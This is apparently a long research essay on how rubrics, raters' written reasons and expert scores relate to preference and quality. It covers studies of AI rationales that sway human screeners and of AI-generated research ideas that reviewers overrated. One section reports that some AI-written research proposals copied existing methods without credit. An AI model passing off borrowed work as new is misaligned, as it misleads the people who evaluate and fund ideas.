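Two people read 50 texts per task on which the full model did much better than the rubrics, and compared them with texts where the gap was small. In 62 percent of the texts they found a quality of the writing itself, usually clarity or a twist. In 22 percent they found one that depends on other texts, mostly novelty of concept, approach or style. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

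The rubrics went wrong in ways that a sensible person might not expect. The criteria for mathematics answers favour a complete derivation, but 60 percent of the upvoted answers that the rubrics underrated only gave a hint and left the rest to the person asking, compared with 20 percent of similar answers that the rubrics rated correctly. The BBC headline "Why is Archie not a prince?" was among the site's most-read. The full model put the chance of that at 86 percent, while the rubrics put it at 10 percent. For conference papers, the rubrics overrated papers that claimed novelty. The word "novel" appeared in 39 percent of the rejected abstracts that the rubrics overrated, compared with 28 percent of comparable ones.

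Spangher and colleagues then added the readers' descriptions of what was missing, some of which language models had drafted, to the rubrics for fifteen tasks. The gap shrank on six tasks, by at most 0.025, and grew on the other nine, because the new criteria added more noise than information. In a separate test on five tasks, criteria that a model generated from the high-gap texts helped no more than criteria it generated from a random split.

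The results were worst for novelty. Five of the descriptions compared a text with others of its kind, and none gave a usable criterion. The judge model answered yes for 99 percent of jokes when asked whether a joke relied on a move that regular readers would find too easy or overused. It judged each joke without seeing any others, whereas the full model had trained on thousands.

Human experts seem to depend on their reading in the same way. In *DeepInstructor*, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 computer science faculty members about how they evaluate research ideas. The faculty consistently put novelty, significance and feasibility first, but they applied these criteria using opinions they had already formed of particular techniques and tasks. Pei and colleagues then built a system that looks up such opinions in 58,607 past peer reviews before it scores an idea, and its scores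 matched human ones more closely than those of existing systems. Anyone can write "novelty" on a rubric, but an expert's score for it is worth more than a layperson's only because of what she has read. That reading may help less with the outputs raters find hardest to explain, which tend to resemble nothing they have read.

In another experiment, Spangher and colleagues had a language model describe each story in 60 words without seeing its votes. A model trained on those descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the same number of full stories and 0.665 for the rubrics. The descriptions kept 77 percent of the full-story model's lead over the rubrics. Removing all evaluative language from them made little difference in a smaller run. This suggests that most of what the rubrics missed could be put into words about a particular story, though nobody had managed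 to write down a general rule for which stories readers prefer.

### Choosing by rubric

People often use ratings just to pick the best of several candidates. Spangher and colleagues define selection regret as the drop in how often the top choice is one people actually preferred when rubrics replace the full model. Across 523 story prompts, the full model's top choice was a preferred story 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for the rubrics' top choice, so the regret was 6.1 percentage points. A random pick would have succeeded 54.2 percent of the time, so the rubrics achieved about two-thirds of the full model's improvement over chance.

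Regret was positive on 13 of 16 tasks. It was 6.7 points for picking the mathematics answer that the asker accepted, but close to zero for competition solutions and zero for code changes. The three tasks about academic papers had no natural groups to choose from, so regret there is only the gap in AUC. Regret was negative only on a cartoon caption contest, where no predictor could see the cartoons.

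All those candidates came from people. To test AI outputs, the researchers had language models write new stories, jokes and mathematics answers, mixed in some human ones, and ranked each pool with both predictors. The rubrics' top-ranked item landed on average at the 69th percentile of the full model's ranking, so choosing by rubric gives up some unwritten preference, at least as the full model measures it. But the full model's top-ranked item landed at only the 71st percentile of the rubrics' ranking, so the loss is almost the same in the other direction. The paper's main text gives the two figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look larger than it is. For mathematics answers, the order was reversed.

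Nobody asked people which of the generated texts they liked, so we can't tell which predictor chose better. In the larger set of story pools, a quarter of the candidates were human stories. The top-scoring candidate was a human story in 74 percent of pools under the rubrics and 55 percent under the full model, which favours the rubrics if the human stories were better. The full model learned its unwritten preferences from a forum for human writers, and those preferences may not apply well to machine prose. Reviewers may likewise misjudge machine prose if they give polish the same weight they gave it in human writing.

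### Preference and quality

A model can predict which texts people prefer without learning which ones are good. On the mathematics site, programs that check formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (an AUC of 0.55 at most). Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, predicted it somewhat better, with an AUC of about 0.65. The answers may all have been correct, so that askers chose by style, or the askers may have been poor judges of correctness. In either case, the full model is learning to imitate the askers.

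So the gap measures something that raters share and rubrics omit, and shared preferences can include shared prejudices. Some of these preferences also seem to change over time. Spangher and colleagues retrained the full model on press releases up to 2021 and tested how well it predicted which releases from 2022–23 journalists would pick up. Its AUC was 0.066 lower than that of a model trained on all years, and also lower than that of the rubrics. A model trained on jokes up to 2018 lost 0.042 on later ones. The rubrics' performance didn't decline in either case. For conference papers the full model lost only 0.011, which is within the margin of error, so what it learned about reviewers seems to stay useful for longer.

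Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. They reached it by ruling out other explanations one at a time, which cannot prove that the remainder is what Polanyi or Collins meant. They also concede that software found or wrote all their criteria, and that no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study.

### Standards that experts can apply

For their white paper on AI answers about news and politics, Goldfarb and colleagues drew on several hundred hours of interviews with experts in various fields, including former intelligence directors. The interviewers showed each expert real AI responses, rather than relying on abstract principles alone, and asked which details had mattered and what would have changed the verdict. (Biederman and Shiffrar similarly got a rule from a chick sexer by having him circle pictures.) Staff then turned the transcripts into written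 standards and revised them until other experts could apply them consistently.

Pairs of experts tested the finished standards by independently applying them to new examples. The automated judge then labelled the same examples. Its F1 score combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Standard | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Automated judge against the experts (F1) |
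|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The alpha for political lean falls just short of 0.67, the minimum Goldfarb and colleagues had set. The other alphas are also uncertain, because each test had only two raters and 100 to 160 examples. For state-controlled sources, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.52 to 0.83.

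These figures show that experts can write down standards for neutrality, which is notoriously hard to define, and that other experts can apply them with fair agreement. They do not show that the standards capture most of what experts care about, since a rubric could have an alpha of 0.83 and still leave out a third of what the experts who wrote it would have preferred without it. Where raters kept disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrote it, which raises agreement whether or not the new version is closer to good judgement. Source types such as scholarly and commercial are also much easier to define than what makes a story gripping. Nobody asked the experts for a holistic rating of the same responses, so the articulability gap cannot be computed.

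One result suggests such a loss even within the system. The experts devised a formula that converts the labels for individual sources into a score for the whole response. The automated judge's whole-response scores correlated only 0.37 with the experts' own. Rubrics that two AI coding agents wrote without expert help did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16, but the comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had seen no expert labels and had only one round of revision.

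All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, and they argue that AI companies need independent evaluation of the kind Forum AI sells. They do report the figure that missed its target, and they acknowledge that expert consensus isn't truth and that another panel might have set different standards. But Forum AI keeps its test sets private so that AI developers can't train for them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

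### Criteria drift

Forum AI's interviewers had good reason to start from real responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched people grade a language model's outputs and found that they needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they could say what their criteria were. Five participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted old ones as they went along. For example, two began by requiring every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

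Drift can improve a rater's criteria, because a rater who has seen more outputs knows better what can go wrong. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports drift among domain experts, but raises the possibility that they were fitting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them rather than discovering what they had wanted all along. A rubric fitted to one batch would describe the next one badly. Raters can reduce this risk by settling their criteria on one batch and scoring another, although the later batch may still contain something that nobody thought of.

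Experts' ratings can change even when the rubric doesn't. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University score research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They included the same human-written idea in both rounds without telling the raters. The reliability of the overall score for that idea was only 0.59. A rater's score would have to change by 4.4 points out of 10 before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. Originality scores were about as reliable as overall scores, but clarity scores were much less reliable (0.28).

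Most of the difference between the two rounds of scores looks like noise rather than the drift suggested by the title. The second score was 0.44 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. The researchers also gave the criteria much the same relative weight in both rounds, and an idea's score under the weights they said they used strongly predicted their overall rating. This seems at odds with the older studies in which judges misreported their own weights. However, someone who likes an idea may score it higher on every criterion, and then almost any set of weights will predict her overall rating.

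Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in scores for the repeated idea. A large improvement was unlikely anyway, because each person had already seen, on average, nearly three of their six second-round AI ideas in the first round.

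## What happens when raters must give reasons

Many rating forms have a box under the score where raters give a reason. There is good evidence that these reasons do not reliably show what influenced the rater, though that is usually one purpose of the box. The other is to make raters more careful, and whether it does so depends on the kind of reason they must give and the kind of judgement they are making.

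### Does the reason show what moved the rater?

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, someone who has to explain a judgement comes up with a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by citing features such as the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested that it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

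The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks defended the shoppers in 2014. A shopper may compare the pairs from left to right and settle on the last one unless it seems worse than the others. Position then affects her choice only through the order in which she looks, and she can honestly say she was judging quality. This is a fair defence of her denial that position influenced her, but her stated reason was still wrong, because the pair she praised for its workmanship was no better made than the rest.

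Other critics challenged the method. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their data may reflect demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter wants to hear. A shopper who has no reason for a choice may invent one because a researcher is waiting for an answer. The paper also objects to treating similar explanations from participants and onlookers as evidence against introspection. If a fire alarm goes off and I leave the building, an onlooker and I will give the same explanation, but I am not guessing. Critics also reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that its participants had access to what had influenced them.

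People asked for a reason will often give one whether or not they have one. This claim has held up better than the stronger claim that people never know their own reasons, which is probably wrong. The objection about demand characteristics even supports the weaker claim, since raters filling in a box on a form are under much the same pressure to give a reason as participants questioned by a researcher.

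In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even counting those who later said they had suspected something. For the other swaps, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found no real difference in how specific, emotional or certain people's reasons were for swapped and genuine choices.

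Participants had nothing at stake and were judging strangers' faces, whereas an expert who had spent an hour on a research proposal would presumably notice if someone swapped it for another. But the experiment shows that people can give a specific and confident reason for a preference they never had, so a reader can infer very little from how well a rater's explanation is written.

### Criteria that come after the verdict

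Experts have more plausible reasons to offer than shoppers do, because their field provides a list. In 2011, Sue Bloxham, Pete Boyd and Susan Orr asked twelve lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while marking students' work. They mostly judged each piece as a whole. Those who used the written criteria tended to do so near the end, to check or justify a grade they had largely settled on. Sven Hug's 2024 study of grant reviewing also casts doubt on the idea that referees score each criterion and add up the results.

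In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) list ten criteria from thirteen sets of instructions to reviewers, and point out that no explicit rule connects the criteria to a reviewer's recommendation. They argue that only one of the ten, whether the paper reports everything it should, is fairly easy to settle from the manuscript. They think there is no reliable truth to check novelty or significance against when the decision is made. A reviewer who dislikes a paper can therefore write "limited novelty", and nobody can show at the time that this is wrong.

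Raters who judge first and apply the criteria afterwards aren't always making a mistake. A lecturer who has marked essays for thirty years may recognise a good one at once and then look for words to tell the student why, and her grade could still be sound. But a reader may mistake high scores on five criteria for five separate pieces of evidence when they all record the same overall impression.

Creativity researchers have found that raters can agree on a score without agreeing on the reasons for it. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Orwig and colleagues in which judges gave the same creativity scores but explained them in noticeably different language. Some drew more on memory, for example, and others were more analytical.

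Their own experiment shows that raters' explanations can change while their accuracy stays about the same. They analysed ratings from 72 people with degrees in science or engineering, who scored the originality of solutions to practical problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. The raters explained each score in a sentence or two, then rated the solution for cleverness, remoteness from everyday ideas and uncommonness. About half of them had first seen three example solutions with scores. Those without examples made more comparisons in their explanations, and their originality scores were more closely related to their remoteness ratings. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Their scores correlated with trained engineers' earlier scores at 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them. The experiment only compares ratings with other ratings, and a language model coded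 the explanations. Still, someone who read only the explanations might have concluded that the two groups were measuring different things.

### Does giving reasons change the rating?

Wilson, this time with Jonathan Schooler, tested this in 1991 with strawberry jam. They bought five jams that experts for the magazine Consumer Reports had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, and had 49 students taste all of them. Before rating the jams, some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the others filled in a questionnaire on an unrelated subject. The students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who listed reasons.

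Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that some features of a jam are easier to talk about than others. A student who has just written about lumps gives them too much weight and changes her rating to fit what she wrote. A rubric that leaves out part of what people prefer has the same defect, but here the rater herself leaves out part of what she prefers.

The experiment is small for the conclusions drawn from it. The students were not experts, and the benchmark was expert opinion, which is an odd standard for what a student enjoys eating. A related claim, that people choose better among complicated options when distracted than when they deliberate, has held up poorly. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it on 399 people in 2015 and found no such advantage.

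A similar effect in memory has been tested much more rigorously. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Of those who then wrote a description of the robber's face, 38 percent picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64 percent of those who did something else. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing. In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the work under a plan registered in advance. In 31 laboratories, participants who wrote the description straight after the video were only 4 percentage points less accurate than those who wrote none. In 22 laboratories, participants wrote it after a 20-minute delay, just before they saw the line-up, and were 16 points less accurate than those who wrote none.

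The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared, and it depends heavily on timing. The larger figure came from the version closer to a rater's task, since raters usually write the reason and pick the score within minutes of each other. But Laura Mickes and John Wixted pointed out that the robber was in every line-up. A witness who has struggled to describe a face may become less willing to pick anyone, which would reduce correct identifications even if she remembers the face just as well. Similarly, if scores fall when a form asks for reasons, raters may have become worse at telling good outputs from bad, or they may only have become stricter.

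Expertise offers some protection. Joseph Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, describe it and then try to recognise it among others. Describing the wine impaired recognition in untrained wine drinkers but not in trained experts, presumably because the experts had the vocabulary to describe what they tasted. This suggests that giving reasons may not impair experts' ratings of familiar outputs. An expert rating a very strange output may be more like the untrained drinker, able to notice more than she can describe, though the experiments didn't test this.

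The effect of giving reasons also depends on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made students worse at predicting how much other students would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon.

### Reasons that help

One kind of reason, a quoted passage that supports the rating, does seem to improve ratings. In 2016, Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgements of whether a web page was relevant to a search query. They required some of the workers to copy out the passage that supported their answer. These judgements were more reliable, and once workers were used to the task, copying the passage took them almost no extra time.

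A worker can copy out a passage to support her answer without knowing anything about her own mind, and anyone else can check whether the passage supports it. The chick sexer who circled the part of each picture that mattered was doing much the same thing. Pointing works less well when an output's value is spread across the whole of it, or when its value lies in its difference from everything else in the field, since no passage in a proposal proves that the idea is new.

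Research on accountability covers a slightly different case, in which people know in advance that they will have to justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. Their audience must be well informed, want accuracy, and care more about how they reached the judgement than about how things turned out. They must also not know the audience's views, because otherwise they tend to say what it wants to hear.

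Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found support for this last condition in 1996. People who expected to explain their procedure made better judgements, while people who expected to answer only for their results did not, and in some respects did worse. Worrying about results puts people under pressure without helping them see what to do differently.

But having to justify a procedure does not always help, and this matters for outputs that are hard to explain. Bart de Langhe and colleagues reported in 2011 that it helped when the right answer was a simple sum of the cues, but not when it depended on how the cues combined. It improved people's weighing of separate cues, but not the judgements they made by comparing a case with remembered ones. The value of move 37 depended on how cues combined, so having to defend a procedure would probably not have helped a professional judge it.

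### When the machine supplies the reason

A rater who can't explain a judgement can now get an explanation from a language model. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment on the effects of this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, who were mostly students, screened 48 entries to a competition on access to health care. They had to pass or fail each entry while a two-and-a-half-minute countdown ran on the screen.

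Each person worked under two of three conditions. In one, they had no help from AI. In another, they saw whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had passed or failed the entry on each of five criteria. In the third, they also saw a rationale of around 200 words for each verdict.

MIT Solve's staff regarded three of the criteria as factual: whether the solution had reached the prototype stage, whether it addressed the challenge, and whether it used technology. They regarded the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The table shows the percentage of entries that screeners passed, grouped by the AI's recommendation.

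| AI's recommendation | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76.3 | 56.0 | 44.5 |

Most of the AI's influence came from its verdict. Screeners without AI agreed with the verdicts, which they couldn't see, 54 percent of the time (kappa of about 0.14), while kappa was roughly 0.5 in both conditions with AI. The rationale had a further effect only when the AI rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, where screeners were least able to check it. In those cases, the rationale lowered the pass rate by another 11.5 percentage points.

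The AI swayed experts about as much as community screeners, except when it recommended passing an entry. In those cases, verdicts with rationales raised the pass rate by about 16 points among community screeners and only 3 among experts. But "expert" meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve, such as an employee or a judge, so we can learn little from the experiment about specialists in health care. Specialists may resist an AI's influence better when they have something to check. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were better at spotting an AI's errors about skin cancer than people without medical training, who tended to go along with its wrong answers.

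Lane and colleagues also suggest that more engaged screeners, as measured by mouse clicks, were more willing to overrule the AI. In their regression, screeners who clicked more passed fewer of the entries that the AI had failed on a factual criterion. This was true in every condition, though the tendency was weaker when a rationale was on the screen. The regression therefore doesn't quite support their report that, with a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to pass these entries.

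### Did the borrowed reasons improve the decisions?

Following the AI could have been wise. The researchers had made it strict. They told it to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion, and they failed any entry it scored below 75 percent on any of the five criteria, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The AI rejected 28 of the 48 entries and wrote a confident paragraph justifying each rejection.

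To see whether screeners had chosen well, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges score the same entries. Without AI, the judges rated the entries that screeners passed 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they failed. The difference was 0.37 when screeners saw only the AI's verdicts and 0.31 when they also saw its rationales. For feasibility, the difference was very slightly larger with rationales than with verdicts alone. Lane and colleagues conclude that verdicts alone worked best, but the differences between the two AI conditions are small, and 3,002 decisions about only 48 entries aren't enough to show which condition was better.

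The conclusion has also changed between versions of the study. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that screeners made better decisions with AI verdicts than without AI, whether or not the verdicts came with rationales. Adding rationales made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the 2026 version, verdicts improved decisions only when given without rationales. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and to overrule the AI less often when it was wrong. The versions differ on whether a verdict with a rationale is better than no AI at all, but none found that adding the rationale improved decisions overall. All of them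 judge decisions by how closely they match the opinion of other experts, because nobody yet knows which of the 48 solutions will work.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. That seems sensible for matters of opinion, but the wider evidence is unsettled. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". Their August 2026 revision reported that the differences in catching mistakes were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055) and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

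A reason borrowed from the AI changes what the record means, whether or not it changes the decision. Suppose a screener has a vague doubt about an entry, reads the AI's paragraph, agrees with it and fails the entry. The file now contains a clear explanation, so the explanation failure seems to have gone away, but nothing in the file shows that the screener saw the flaw. Similarly, a Go commentator who read out an engine's analysis of move 37 would sound as if he understood the move, whether or not he did. Lane and colleagues warn that the AI's paragraph may not even show how the model reached its verdict, since it is plausible text generated by the same process as the verdict.

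Borrowing the AI's rationale also makes a panel look more reliable than it is. All the screeners who saw a rationale for a given entry saw the same one, so they shared any mistake in it, and averaging more of their ratings would not remove it. Several of MIT Solve's staff suggested letting people form an opinion before they see the AI's. If the form also records that first opinion, a reader can tell how much of the final rating is the rater's own. This takes more time, which reduces the time savings the AI was meant to provide.

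### What a reader can learn from the box

A reason is evidence that an output is good only if raters are more likely to give such a reason for good outputs than for bad ones. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds that the output is good, given the reason = odds beforehand × (chance of such a reason if it is good / chance of such a reason if it is bad)

In an invented example, half of the outputs that a rater has scored highly are good. If she writes a fluent reason for 80 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and her fluency doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Choice blindness suggests that the ratio is not far above 1 for some judgements. If she must instead point to a feature that a second person can find in the output, and does so for 60 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, the ratio is 3, and such a reason raises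 the chance that the output is good from 50 to 75 percent. A reason that someone can check, even a clumsy one, may therefore be more useful than an eloquent but uncheckable one.

A missing reason can also be a good or bad sign, depending on the rater. If she can usually explain her high scores and gives no reason mostly when she is guessing, a missing reason is a bad sign. It could be a good sign if she mostly leaves reasons out when an output is good in a way she has never seen before. Chick sexers, for example, could not give reasons for many of their correct calls. Where outcomes are known, anyone can find out which kind of rater she is by comparing how often her explained and unexplained ratings turn out to be right. No one has to interpret the reasons. This works only if the form lets her leave the box empty, because a rater who must give a reason will write one even when she has none.

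## Do ratings of novel ideas match how the ideas turn out?

The sceptic's argument starts from the plausible claim that a rating measures quality only if it varies with quality. It is hard to test whether expert ratings do, because experts usually score a research idea before anyone has tried it, and most ideas that score badly are never tried. But a few researchers have tracked what happened to ideas after experts rated them, and others have asked experts to predict results that already existed.

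### The same ideas before and after the work

The fullest test comes from two linked studies at Stanford University. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write one idea each. Every idea had to be about prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing its instructions. Such ideas take few resources to test.

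The competing ideas came from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each of seven topics, it generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style. In a small check, experts could tell the human proposals from the AI ones only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from, and wrote a reason for each score.

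The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap that held up in three analyses. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10).

The comparison was uneven because, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out, the program picked from a large pool of ideas while each person supplied just one. Most of the writers (37 of 49) thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. So we can learn little from the study about people's best ideas. But the reviewers saw only the proposals, and we can still ask whether their scores predicted how the ideas turned out.

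Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The researchers chose a topic and received an idea at random. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers.

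| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas on all four measures, by more than chance would explain. The AI ideas lost their lead and finished slightly behind, though with only 43 ideas that final difference could be luck. The difference looks more certain in an analysis that treats every review as independent, but reviews of the same paper are not independent, so the more cautious result deserves more weight.

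The second set of scores also consists of ratings, and novelty and excitement are matters of opinion in both rounds. The later effectiveness score comes closest to measuring an outcome, because those reviewers had the experimental results and scored how far the method beat competing methods. The earlier reviewers had to guess. One of them wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict," and added that it would be a solid paper if the experiments worked.

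### Why the AI ideas fell

Some of the fall could come from how people carried out the ideas. Six of the AI proposals included a study with human judges, which the researchers replaced with an automatic one to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited about an idea because native speakers would rate the outputs. But leaving out those six ideas makes almost no difference to the results.

Chance in which ideas were selected accounts for a bit more of the gap. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. When a sample scores unusually high or low by chance, part of the difference tends to disappear when raters score it again. If all of it disappeared here, that would explain 0.79 of the 1.83 points by which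 the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, leaving more than a point unexplained.

The oddest fall is in novelty. The AI ideas lost a full point, even though the method in the paper was the same as in the proposal and so can't have become less new. Changes in an idea's novelty score also correlated strongly (0.81) with changes in its overall score. Reviewers who are disappointed by weak results may see less novelty in the method as well, or the first reviewers may have overrated the AI ideas.

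*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) found evidence that raters give AI ideas too much credit for novelty. Thirteen experts were given 50 research documents written by AI and told to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Most of the documents were new proposals from the Stanford program. The experts judged that 24 percent copied an existing method or borrowed most of one from two or three papers without credit, and the original papers' authors agreed. The figure rises to 36 percent if it includes cases where those authors couldn't be reached. The confirmed cases included two of the four AI proposals that the Stanford team had published as examples.

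That study included no human proposals, so it doesn't show that AI ideas are less original than human ones. Experts told to look for copying might also have found plenty in ideas that people wrote in a few hours. The study does show how much a reviewer can miss. In the first Stanford study, only 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper as a reason for doubting an idea's novelty. Another person can check that kind of reason, but finding the paper takes a search, and the reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal.

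Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and current models may produce ideas that do better when tried. The evidence about reviewers is less likely to become outdated. The reviewers had relevant publications and clear definitions for each score, and they did not know which proposals came from an AI. They still preferred a set of ideas that did no better once people tried them.

### How much of a score is noise?

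A funder or a laboratory usually wants to know which particular idea to back, which is harder to judge than which group of ideas is better on average. The Stanford scores were little help with this. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. With 24 AI ideas, a correlation has to pass about 0.40 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the −0.32 for excitement that Si and colleagues highlight is weak evidence that the more exciting AI ideas did worse.

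Correlations near zero can mean that ratings respond to the wrong things, or only that they are too noisy for a real relationship to show. A re-analysis of the first study's data helps to separate the two. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, took the 228 novelty ratings of 98 ideas, 49 from people and 49 from the AI. They split each idea's ratings into two halves at random, measured how well the halves agreed, and repeated this 2,000 times. The average correlation was 0.262. The Spearman–Brown formula turns that into an estimate for the whole panel:

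2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) = 0.415

The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.113 to 0.605. Yu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is approximate. Ideas had two to four ratings, so some halves were unequal, and the formula assumes a different kind of correlation from the rank correlation they used.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough figure for one reviewer. An idea had 228 / 98 = 2.33 ratings on average, so

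r = 0.415 / (2.33 − 1.33 × 0.415) = 0.23

To reach a reliability of 0.80 with reviewers like these, a panel would need 4 × (1 − 0.23) / 0.23, or about 13 people per idea. This number is approximate, and so is the estimate it is based on. The ends of the interval give 6 reviewers and more than 70. Even 6 is more than twice the number who reviewed a typical idea in the study.

The panel's estimated reliability for feasibility was 0.219, with an interval that includes zero. Ratings from two or three experts reading the same plan therefore gave almost no consistent information about whether anyone could carry it out.

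This much noise limits what can be learned from the follow-up. The observed correlation between two noisy scores equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the first panel's reliability was 0.415 and the second's was 0.6 (a guess), a true correlation of 1 would appear as only 0.50, and a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.20. A study of 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas is too small to distinguish 0.20 from zero. The early scores may contain some useful information about individual ideas, but two or three reviews are too few to extract it.

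The AI ideas' average rating fell over a point more than the human ideas' average, so many of the first reviewers must have erred in the same direction. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out in each group's average.

### Forecasting which idea works

A cleaner test replaces the second panel with published benchmark results, which are outcomes in the strict sense. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods compared in the same published paper and asked which of the two had won on more of the benchmarks. They recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs between them. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement and had to write down their reasons.

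The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent, so the experts may have had some skill. But they had far less than people assume when they put an expert in charge of choosing projects.

Wen and colleagues also report 60 percent for the best expert on each topic, as a ceiling on human performance. That figure isn't evidence of skill either, because they picked the best expert after seeing the answers and each topic had only nine pairs on average. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of the five would get about 69 percent right on average.

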